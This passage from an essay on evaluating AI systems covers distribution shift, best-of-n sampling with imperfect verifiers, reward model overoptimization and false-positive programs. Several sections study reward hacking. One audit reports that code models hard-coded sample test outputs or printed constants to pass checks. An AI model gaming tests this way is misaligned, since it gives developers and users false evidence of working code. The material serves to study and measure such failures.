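Random questions from the whole range would catch that rule, but they can miss rarer faults. A misprinted Book B for adding pairs of ten-digit numbers might lose any carry that has passed through five consecutive columns. A random pair triggers this fault about once in 44,000 times, so the book would pass a thousand random tests about 98% of the time. It would still get 999,999 + 1 wrong. Shieber's conclusion is true of this book, which does have a general capacity to add, but someone whose work involves a lot of round numbers could not rely on it.

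The guarantee also covers only the questions the tester might have drawn. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which a tester keeps to topics the program handles well and the transcript looks impressive to everyone else. With language models this can happen by accident, since nobody can sample evenly from everything users might type. Levesque is accordingly more cautious in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) than in his earlier paper. He observes that simple tricks can produce a good imitation of a behaviour, and says that the science of AI should study the behaviour itself and what it depends on.

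### Accuracy on the line

Experiments can test whether real systems have faults of this kind, and one large body of results favours the behavioural view. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

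On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten categories | A new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photos | A new set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
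| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Deep networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all lay on the same CIFAR-10 line. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training photos and labels a new one by finding the most similar of them, which makes it the closest thing in the study to Block's tape. A model's method affects how far up the line it gets, but its accuracy on the familiar test already shows that. So for this shift, once we know that accuracy, learning what kind of model it is hardly changes the forecast.

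The line does not say that models do equally well on both datasets. They usually do worse on the shifted one, by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simple mathematical case in which a classifier has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. The shift moves the centres of the clouds and changes their spread. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

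Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

where α is the factor by which the shift scales the original distance between the centres and γ is the factor by which it scales the spread. The same transformation makes the lines in the real data straight. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% familiar accuracy should get about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% should get about 95%.

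The result assumes that the shift also pushes the centres in a random direction unrelated to the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, accuracy on familiar data may predict accuracy on shifted data very poorly. A natural shift can have the same effect, as when the skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink is used on unmarked skin.

The pattern also failed on some of the real data. In one task, models detected tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% familiar accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding a simple kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 photos also weakened the linear relationship, giving an R² of 0.44, although noise with the same statistical structure as the photos gave 0.93. On the wildlife photos, pretrained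 models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so training history helped predict accuracy on the shifted photos even when familiar accuracy was known.

Miller and colleagues never found the opposite pattern, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) reports it on the same tumour data and on four of five other real datasets. Developers commonly choose between models by their accuracy on familiar data, so on datasets like these they may choose one that does worse on shifted data.

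More recent work suggests that the straight lines partly reflect the choice of test data. Models can rely on spurious correlations, which are cues that help on familiar data and mislead elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on cows in pasture and camels in sand, which may classify any animal on grass as a cow. A test set with no camels on grass can't reveal this problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show the line because they leave out the shifts that would make such cues misleading.

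Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found the problem inside existing benchmarks, where averages over the whole test set had hidden it. They searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the line breaks down. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models most accurate on familiar data got wrong. Such a search will find some examples by chance, but the groups they found were coherent in meaning, and the researchers tried to separate them from examples that are simply hard.

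*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares a range of methods built to forecast accuracy under distribution shift and finds that they also fail on datasets whose subgroups involve strong spurious correlations. When the subgroups were ordinary image categories, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 (1 would be a perfect ranking).

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. For language models it is harder to say what counts as familiar data, since they train on so much text. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tests a mild shift, rewording questions without changing what they ask. Among larger models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with consistency across paraphrases. Among smaller ones the correlation was −0.51, so the more accurate models tended to be less consistent. If the pattern for larger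 models holds for today's much stronger systems, their test scores should predict fairly well how they handle rewording. That would not show that the scores also predict how they handle a shift that removes a cue they depend on.

A forecaster who relies on the line therefore has to judge whether a new shift is like the ones that produced it, and a model's score on familiar data doesn't help with that. Drawing the line also requires testing other models on the shifted data.

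### Useful answers and right reasons

Many people who build or use AI systems would say they don't need a general theory of generalization, because they can check the answers they care about. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that he aims to be useful and to speed up scientific research. On this view, a checked proof is valuable however the model found it. Chess is an older example. Brute-force search beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, though people had found that hard to imagine, and the result did not depend on whether the program understood chess.

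Mitchell gives one of the best examples for this position, although she does not fully accept it. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, relies on what she calls "incredibly complex statistical associations". Nobody knows what these associations are, "but they seem to work". On this view, if language models can do for mathematics what AlphaFold did for biology, people should use them and verify the results.

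Laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction, so biologists have a long record of correct and incorrect predictions. Other systems may lack this advantage. When biologists rely on a prediction for a protein that nobody has measured, they extrapolate from that record, much as Miller and colleagues extrapolate along a line. The less the new protein resembles the measured ones, the riskier this becomes.

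Mitchell's reservation is that people will also want to trust these systems where nobody can verify the answers, and in those cases she wants them to be right for the right reasons. Suppose a government asks a model which of two treaties would better prevent a war. The government can sign only one, so it will never learn what would have happened under the other. The behavioural argument needs a record of successes, and the model can't build one from such questions, however many it answers.

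Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, gives a reason to doubt that a good record in mathematics and programming could stand in for the missing one. Developers can check whether code runs and whether a proof is correct, which gives them clear signals for training. He suspects that models absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to assemble plausible results that something else can then verify, mostly without learning a general procedure. This is a hypothesis, and Bubeck dismisses much of the critical research as based on obsolete models. But if Kambhampati is right, success in checkable fields would be weak evidence of how models will perform in fields with no such signals and nothing to catch their mistakes.

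Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, takes a position in between. He wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Testers can partly check this from a model's behaviour, for instance by giving it longer and longer versions of the same problem. It is harder to see how they could check it for the treaties, where nobody can write down the algorithm the model should apply.

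Mitchell's condition has its own difficulty, because reasons can make up for a missing record only if people can find out what those reasons were. A government that cannot check the model's answer about the treaties may be no better able to check its reasons, especially since Mitchell says that a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside it.

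## The view that what counts is how the answer was selected

A view between Block's and the behaviourists' treats the way an answer was selected as evidence of its quality. A model's reasons may be hard to discover, but a log can record how many answers it produced and which check the accepted one passed. If a model usually solves problems of a given kind, an answer that passes a check is probably correct. If it almost never solves them, and someone kept sampling until an answer passed, the accepted answer may well be wrong. On this view, the route is the procedure around the model, and it matters because people often can't inspect an answer's quality directly.

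### What a pass is worth

Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right and e the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, and suppose that right answers always pass. A sample is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)e. By Bayes' theorem, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

If a check passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, then e = 0.02. When the model is right one time in five, 1,000 samples contain 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones, of which 16 pass. So 200 of the 216 accepted answers are right, or about 93%. When the model is right only once in 1,000 tries, 100,000 samples contain 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones, of which 1,998 pass. Then 100 of the 2,098 accepted answers are right, or about 5%.

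The check is equally good in both cases, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor, 1/e, which is 50 here. That raises odds of 1 to 4 to 12.5 to 1, or about 93%, but it raises odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 20. For the weaker model to reach 93%, the check would have to let through no more than about one in 12,500 wrong answers.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that reasons its way to a single answer. If the model is right half the time on problems of this kind, an answer that passes is 98% likely to be correct. If it is right once in 1,000 tries, an answer that passes is only 5% likely to be correct, however sensible the reasoning looks. So on this view, compact reasoning only deserves more trust than sampling where its p is higher.

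### One task and many tasks

The number of samples does not appear in the formula. If the samples are independent, p and e are known for the task, and someone takes the first answer that passes, earlier rejections don't change the chance that this answer is right. An answer accepted on the 400th attempt is then as trustworthy as one accepted on the first.

But people rarely know p for a given task. Suppose a model is given 1,000 tasks. p is 0.5 for half of them and 0.001 for the other half, and e is still 0.02. The table shows what happens if the procedure stops at the first pass or when it runs out of samples.

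| Samples allowed per task | Answers accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 250 | 15 | 94% |
| 10 | 595 | 494 | 101 | 83% |
| 100 | 940 | 511 | 429 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 514 | 486 | 51% |

Unlimited sampling solves about twice as many tasks as a single sample, but it also accepts over 30 times as many wrong answers. Nearly all the easy tasks produce an accepted answer within ten samples. After that, almost every new acceptance comes from a hard task, where 95% of accepted answers are wrong. Whether the extra sampling is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used. A mathematician with time to read 1,000 candidate solutions might want the extra correct ones, while a company that ships every accepted answer unread would do better to stop early.

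An observer who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones can use the number of attempts as a clue. In this example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is 94% likely to be correct. That falls to 61% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt and to 9% if it comes on the tenth.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a general version of this. If e is the same for every task and nothing is known about p beforehand, the later the first pass comes, the more likely it is to be a false positive. They also checked the prediction on real solutions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched a reference. Three people with PhDs in mathematics judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, based on how many attempts it took to get a pass, without knowing which group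 a solution came from. The judges rejected 28% of solutions where a pass took one or two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight.

With 100 solutions per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is too large for that. The program had already compared the final answers with a reference, so many of the rejected solutions probably reached the right number through bad reasoning. Rao and colleagues call these lucky guesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether to trust a solution's reasoning than about wrong final answers.

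The assumption that e is constant is also doubtful, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong answer passes more easily on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. If hard tasks also have more tempting wrong answers, the table's figures are too optimistic.

### Picking the highest score

Many scorers rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The number of samples then matters even on a single task, because each new sample is another chance for the scorer to greatly overrate an answer. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions. When every bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated it and so pays too much.

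Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will score about 4.6 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the answer's true quality is only about 2.3.

| Answers sampled | Winner's average score | Winner's real quality | Real quality if the scorer made no errors |
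|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's score is higher than its quality, but selection still helps. An answer with quality 2.3 is better than about 99% of the model's answers, and the winner's quality keeps rising as n grows. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the winning score would come from quality.

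Heavy-tailed errors change this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. If quality and error are both normal, the most likely explanation for a score of 10 is 5 points of each, which is about 72 billion times more likely than average quality with an error of 10. If the error is instead always above 1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x², average quality with an error of 10 becomes about 34,000 times more likely than an even split. A very high score then suggests a very large scoring error. With this kind of error, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers has a quality of about 0.08 on average, instead of 2.3.

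Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They assume that quality and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that quality has a much lighter tail. If someone selects only answers that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers. If instead the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

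To see which case applies to real scorers, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small and are now old. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice, for example because a scorer's mistakes may depend on how good the answer is.

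Without independence, more patterns are possible. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. A developer who samples past it uses more computation and gets worse answers on average.

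A scorer can look accurate in ordinary testing and still cause such a decline. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a scorer by its average squared error on the answers a model usually gives. Large mistakes on rare answers hardly affect this average, but selection favors those answers. They prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical size. p also reappears in their analysis as "coverage", a measure of how much probability the model already gives to good answers. If the scorer's average error stays the same, making right answers 100 times rarer can make the worst-case loss ten times larger.

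### How far selection moves a model

Best-of-n changes which answers users see, and there is a limit to how large this change can be. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-n makes it, then average this over the answers that best-of-n returns. The result is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score, so that a random sample's rank u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of n samples then has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

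For n = 1,000 the bound is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. If best-of-n made every answer it returned e ≈ 2.7 times likelier, the divergence would be one nat. At 5.9 nats, a typical returned answer has become about 370 times likelier. No answer can become more than n times likelier, and people also use this limit in arguments about the safety of this kind of search.

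Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact for long answers, where the model is unlikely to write the same text twice among its n samples, but it can be far too high for short ones. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the scorer prefers yes, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, even with a million samples.

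A small divergence may also wrongly suggest that little has changed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound for the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the original model's answers. For n = 1,000, that bound is about 992 nats. The original model gives an answer from the lower-scoring half of its range half the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 1 time in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The 5.9 nats mean only that the original model could plausibly have produced whatever best-of-1,000 returns.

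The bound also does not guarantee that the winner is good. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose extremes become rare at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. It shows that the winner's average score grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). So best-of-n avoids the worst failure that Kwa and colleagues found for training with a divergence penalty, in which a model can reach enormous scores while hardly changing its original behaviour. But even a modest score may consist mostly of error.

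### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory's history should affect how much people believe it. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, distinguishes prediction, where a scientist deduces an experiment's result from a theory and then observes it, from accommodation, where the scientist builds a theory to fit existing data. William Whewell thought in the 1840s that true theories should predict as well as explain. John Maynard Keynes replied in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary", arguing that what matters is the evidence and how varied it is.

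Sampling and selection is a form of accommodation, since the procedure keeps a program because it fits examples already available. The intuition that accommodation deserves less credit than prediction is strong. Lipton imagines one son who shows skill at archery by shooting an arrow into a bull's-eye on a barn, and another who shows none because he shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow.

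Lipton thinks the comparison proves less than it seems to, because it concerns the archer's skill, whereas people who assess a theory want to know about the theory. Different data would have refuted the theory whether or not its author had seen them first. Similarly, a program that returns the largest number either reproduces [9,2,7] → 9 or doesn't, and it would not be a better program if its author hadn't seen that example.

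The archer's skill can still be evidence about where an unseen arrow went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same statement about the 100 tosses, but the second person's prediction for the last toss is far more credible. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person has probably found some way to predict the coin.

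Bob's correct guesses are less impressive if many people were guessing. If 1,024 people guess ten coin tosses at random, on average one of them gets all ten right, and that person's next guess is still no better than chance. Each person made a genuine prediction, but picking out the winner afterwards is accommodation. A model that writes 1,000 programs is like the crowd, so a report that mentions only the winning program omits information needed to judge how well it will generalize.

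Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly collects data, fits a theory to them, then announces those data as a prediction. Most people would feel she has exaggerated the support for her theory. A developer who samples 10,000 answers and presents the best one as a single attempt does much the same.

Lipton's own explanation is that accommodation encourages fudging. Scientists want a theory that is simple and also fits varied data. If they already know an awkward result, they may complicate the theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing, but they can't tell which complication to add for a result they don't know. He compares this with a drug trial in which doctors don't know who received the placebo and so can't let that knowledge bias their judgement.

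Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more precise account. Real data contain random errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has usually fitted the errors too. This is overfitting, and it makes predictions about new data worse. One guard against it is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a family of curves by

log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k,

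where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Adding a parameter never worsens the best fit, but under this criterion it must make the data at least e ≈ 2.7 times more probable to be worth adding.

Hitchcock and Sober then compare two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If nobody can examine the theories, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the data she hadn't used. Annie may have been just as careful, but her theory's fit to the data isn't evidence that she was.

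Accommodation is harmless when it leaves little room for overfitting. In an example that Douglas and Magnus quote, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built her hypothesis to fit the data, but that is no reason to trust it less. Searching through thousands of programs for one that fits three examples leaves much more room for overfitting.

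Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, makes the distinction by how severely the hypothesis was tested. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Marsha's hypothesis passed such a test. A study that compares dozens of childhood experiences with dozens of adult traits and reports only the strongest correlations does not test them severely, because some correlations would appear by chance.

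The same standard applies to a search. Suppose the model never produces a right answer and e is 0.02. One sample still yields an accepted answer 2% of the time, 100 samples do so 87% of the time, and 1,000 samples practically always do. This is consistent with the earlier result that the number of samples drops out for a single task, because that result assumed a known p. We learn very little about p from a search that almost always returns an accepted answer. The check still multiplies the odds by 50, but the starting odds have to be estimated from other evidence.

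### When the history becomes redundant

Most philosophers who favour prediction now defend a weak form of the claim, in which prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. So someone who can observe that virtue directly learns nothing more from knowing which data were predicted. Hitchcock and Sober accept that it no longer matters who predicted what if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if anyone can calculate and compare their Akaike scores.

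In the notation used earlier, T is the record of test results, R is the route and F is the behaviour on a new input. Let C be the program's code. Then

P(F | T, R, C) = P(F | T, C).

Once someone has read "return the largest number", knowing whether the model wrote it on the third attempt or the 900th does not change their forecast. The code does not show whether "largest" is the hidden rule, so the reader has to judge which rule is more plausible. How often the model wrote each rule could help, but only if the reader thinks those frequencies add something to their own judgement.

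Marc Lange's variation on Maher's coin example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the same point. In his version, the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Ann and Bob now seem about equally credible when they predict the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern.

Fresh tests can also replace information about how an answer was selected. Suppose two accepted answers are programs, one 93% likely to be correct and the other 5%, as in the first example. Suppose also that a wrong program would pass each new test half the time, independently of the others. If both programs pass ten new tests, the odds that each is correct rise by a factor of 1,024, which brings the probabilities to more than 99.9% and about 98%. The gap between them shrinks from 88 percentage points to about 2. However, the tests must be new. If the developer discards every program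 that fails them and samples another, the tests become part of the selection. They must also be able to expose the error. If every test list begins with its largest number, no number of tests can expose a program that returns the first number instead of the largest.

With a perfect verifier, e is zero and the share of correct answers is 100% for any p above zero, so the number of failed attempts no longer affects that share.

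The history can also lose its value when people already know that the method is bad. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that if a random process generated a hypothesis, its successful predictions are no sign of a reliable method. He also argues that accommodation has an advantage, because data collected before a theory existed can't have been faked to support it, whereas scientists who already have a theory may be tempted to fake data. Similarly, when a model writes both a program and its tests, it could write the tests to let the program pass. Tests that existed before the program can't have been written for that purpose, so in this respect passing them is more trustworthy evidence.

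Few of these substitutes for history are available for large neural networks, which have no readable code and accept far more inputs than anyone can test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White argues that history keeps some value even for well-informed scientists, because they can never be quite sure how reliable their methods are. Douglas and Magnus also doubt that a debate about people with perfect information has much to do with actual science. Both points apply more strongly to a network that its own developers don't understand.

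The history also stays relevant when the owner reruns the search for every new puzzle, because each puzzle then gets a different program. The number of attempts that earlier puzzles took and the number of accepted programs that later proved wrong are direct evidence about p and e in the next search.

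## What happens when models sample many answers and keep those that pass a check

How often a search returns wrong answers depends on how often the model is right and how often the check accepts a wrong answer, both of which experiments can measure. The results differ so much between unit tests, learned scorers and proof checkers that we can predict little from knowing that a model guessed many times and kept one answer, unless we also know what the check was.

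### Programs that pass their tests

HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests. HumanEval+, a later extension by other researchers, adds many more tests for the same tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the original tests as the verifier and the larger, hidden set to find false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the original tests.

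They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 50 per task on MBPP+, which extends another set of simple tasks in the same way. The models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. On both benchmarks, models that were right less often on a single attempt had a larger share of passing programs that failed the hidden tests. The relation was nearly linear across several model families.

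This puts a ceiling on what sampling can do. Suppose a strong model solves 85% of tasks in one attempt, while only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct. The weak model can't catch up, because extra samples make it likelier to have a passing program without making that program likelier to be correct. In general, the weak model stays behind at any budget if

P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct | its program passes).

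Several of the weaker models were in this position relative to a single attempt by GPT-4o.

The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the link between ability and false positives was stronger on those tasks. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten false positives. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program cut off their decimals but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Code Llama 7B's program sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but returned a repeated word only once. Like "return the first number" in the list puzzle, these programs fit every case in the check but follow a rule that fails on other inputs.

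As the earlier arithmetic showed, a long search is mainly a hint that the model finds the task hard. The experiment doesn't show that sampling makes programs worse. The code itself contains another hint, because false positives followed instructions to use a particular naming style, short lines or comments less often than correct programs did, although the tests didn't check for any of these.

### When a wrong program does damage

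Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many samples someone should take if wrong programs do harm. They awarded one point for a correct program, zero for no answer, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed the check. Taking more samples lost no points. When the penalty was 4 points, each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested scored best with five or fewer attempts.

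Their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model solved 58% of tasks at least half the time, and they counted these as easy. Its samples were right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on the others. A wrong program had a 25% chance of passing the check. If the search stops at the first program that passes, these figures give the following chances for each attempt.

| Attempt | Search ends here with a correct program | Search ends here with a wrong program |
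|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third attempt on, the search is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is therefore best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, it is best to stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all. With no limit on attempts, about 72% of tasks would end with a correct program and 28% with a wrong one.

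The best number of samples varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, false positives increased more slowly with extra samples, and the best number was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Better tests, and tests that share the mistake

All these models are now old, and current ones solve nearly all such tasks. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false positives on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. The problem may well now occur mainly on harder tasks, where current models are right as rarely as the old ones were on HumanEval.

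Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people. Developers often have no such tests and ask a model to write them, which adds another source of failure. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied tasks that contained a false premise. It sampled 64 programs, used model-written tests to choose among them, and counted how often this process selected a bad program when a good one was available. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and reduced these failures by at most about three percentage points on MBPP.

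If the tests had been independent, increasing their number from 5 to 30 should have removed nearly all false positives. But wrong programs will keep passing tests that are based on the same misunderstanding, however many tests are added.

Sampling from more than one model helps a little. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a majority vote among candidate programs to choose the expected output for each test input. The vote was correct 89.9% of the time with four programs from one model, and 92.6% of the time with two programs from each of two models.

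A more direct remedy is to look for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) has a model search for valid inputs of this kind. In the list puzzle, [2,8] would be one. When two programs disagree on an input, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right output. The method also exposed a wrong program that had passed all of a benchmark's official tests, but it can't expose an error that every candidate makes.

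### How often passing programs cheat

A lookup table of the test cases is the extreme example of a program that passes without solving the task. Wu and colleagues checked how often X-Coder, a family of models they trained for competitive programming, writes such programs. They read 700 programs, four for each of 175 problems, and found a hacking pattern in 60. Of these, 56 stored sample inputs and their outputs, and four printed a constant or a similar guess.

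Of the 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct general method, so it didn't need its stored samples. It was the only program with a hacking pattern among the 566 that passed. (That is 81% of the 700, whereas the larger X-Coder model averages 63.4% on the same benchmark, so the audit may have counted passes differently.)

This suggests that hidden tests catch crude cheating almost every time. It is weaker evidence about search, because each program was a single attempt rather than one selected from many. If a search had used the published samples as its check, a program that stored them would have passed. The audit also covered only recognizable tricks, so a program that cuts off decimals by mistake would not have counted.

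A check can also be too weak to reward a model for doing well. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents revive old software. In a task about fluid equations, the three strongest models wrote real numerical solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines, although nothing in the task required one. The evidence that they can write solvers therefore comes from their code rather than their scores. The paper also reports 28 faults in the benchmark's checks, of which 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

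### Scores that rise while quality falls

Essays, advice and many other kinds of answers can't be checked by running tests, so developers often use best-of-n with a learned scorer. These scorers make mistakes even on code. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that they overrate programs that are nearly correct, such as one that uses the wrong division operator or changes a list while looping over it. Programs that failed a basic check ranked about 31 places too high on average. Running that check first and ranking only the programs that passed gave 8.26% lower accuracy than running the full tests but was more than eleven times faster.

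Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed what happens when someone relies on such a scorer more and more heavily. People's true judgements are expensive to collect, so they let one large scorer stand in for the truth and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. As they increased n, the imitators' scores kept going up, while the true score rose, levelled off and could then fall. For best-of-n, the true score roughly followed

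d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the scorer. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a scorer with a smaller β can support a longer search.

A small flaw in the scorer can cause such a fall. Suppose an answer's true quality equals the rank the scorer gives it, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 5% have a true quality of zero. The highest-ranked of n sampled answers then has an average true quality of n/(n+1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

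| Answers sampled | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

This scorer would be right 95% of the time in a test on ordinary answers. But with 50 samples, there is a 92% chance that the pool contains at least one worthless answer, which the scorer will rank first. Khalaf and colleagues built a similar flaw into a real scorer, using 60,000 answers to one prompt. When its scores were wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% once there were about 50 samples.

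### When best-of-n has to get worse

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption and bound how much worse best-of-n can be than a good alternative policy. If we leave out constants and logarithms and measure quality from 0 to 1, the bound is

C/n + ε√n.

C is larger when good answers are rarer in the model's output, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger pool also contains more of the rare answers that the scorer may badly misjudge. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is about 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

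Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is sometimes unavoidable. For any sufficiently large n, there is some combination of model, task and scorer, with an average error of at most ε, for which best-of-n loses about ε√n. This worst-case result doesn't imply that a particular scorer will fail, and under Khalaf and colleagues' result, described earlier, quality can keep rising with n.

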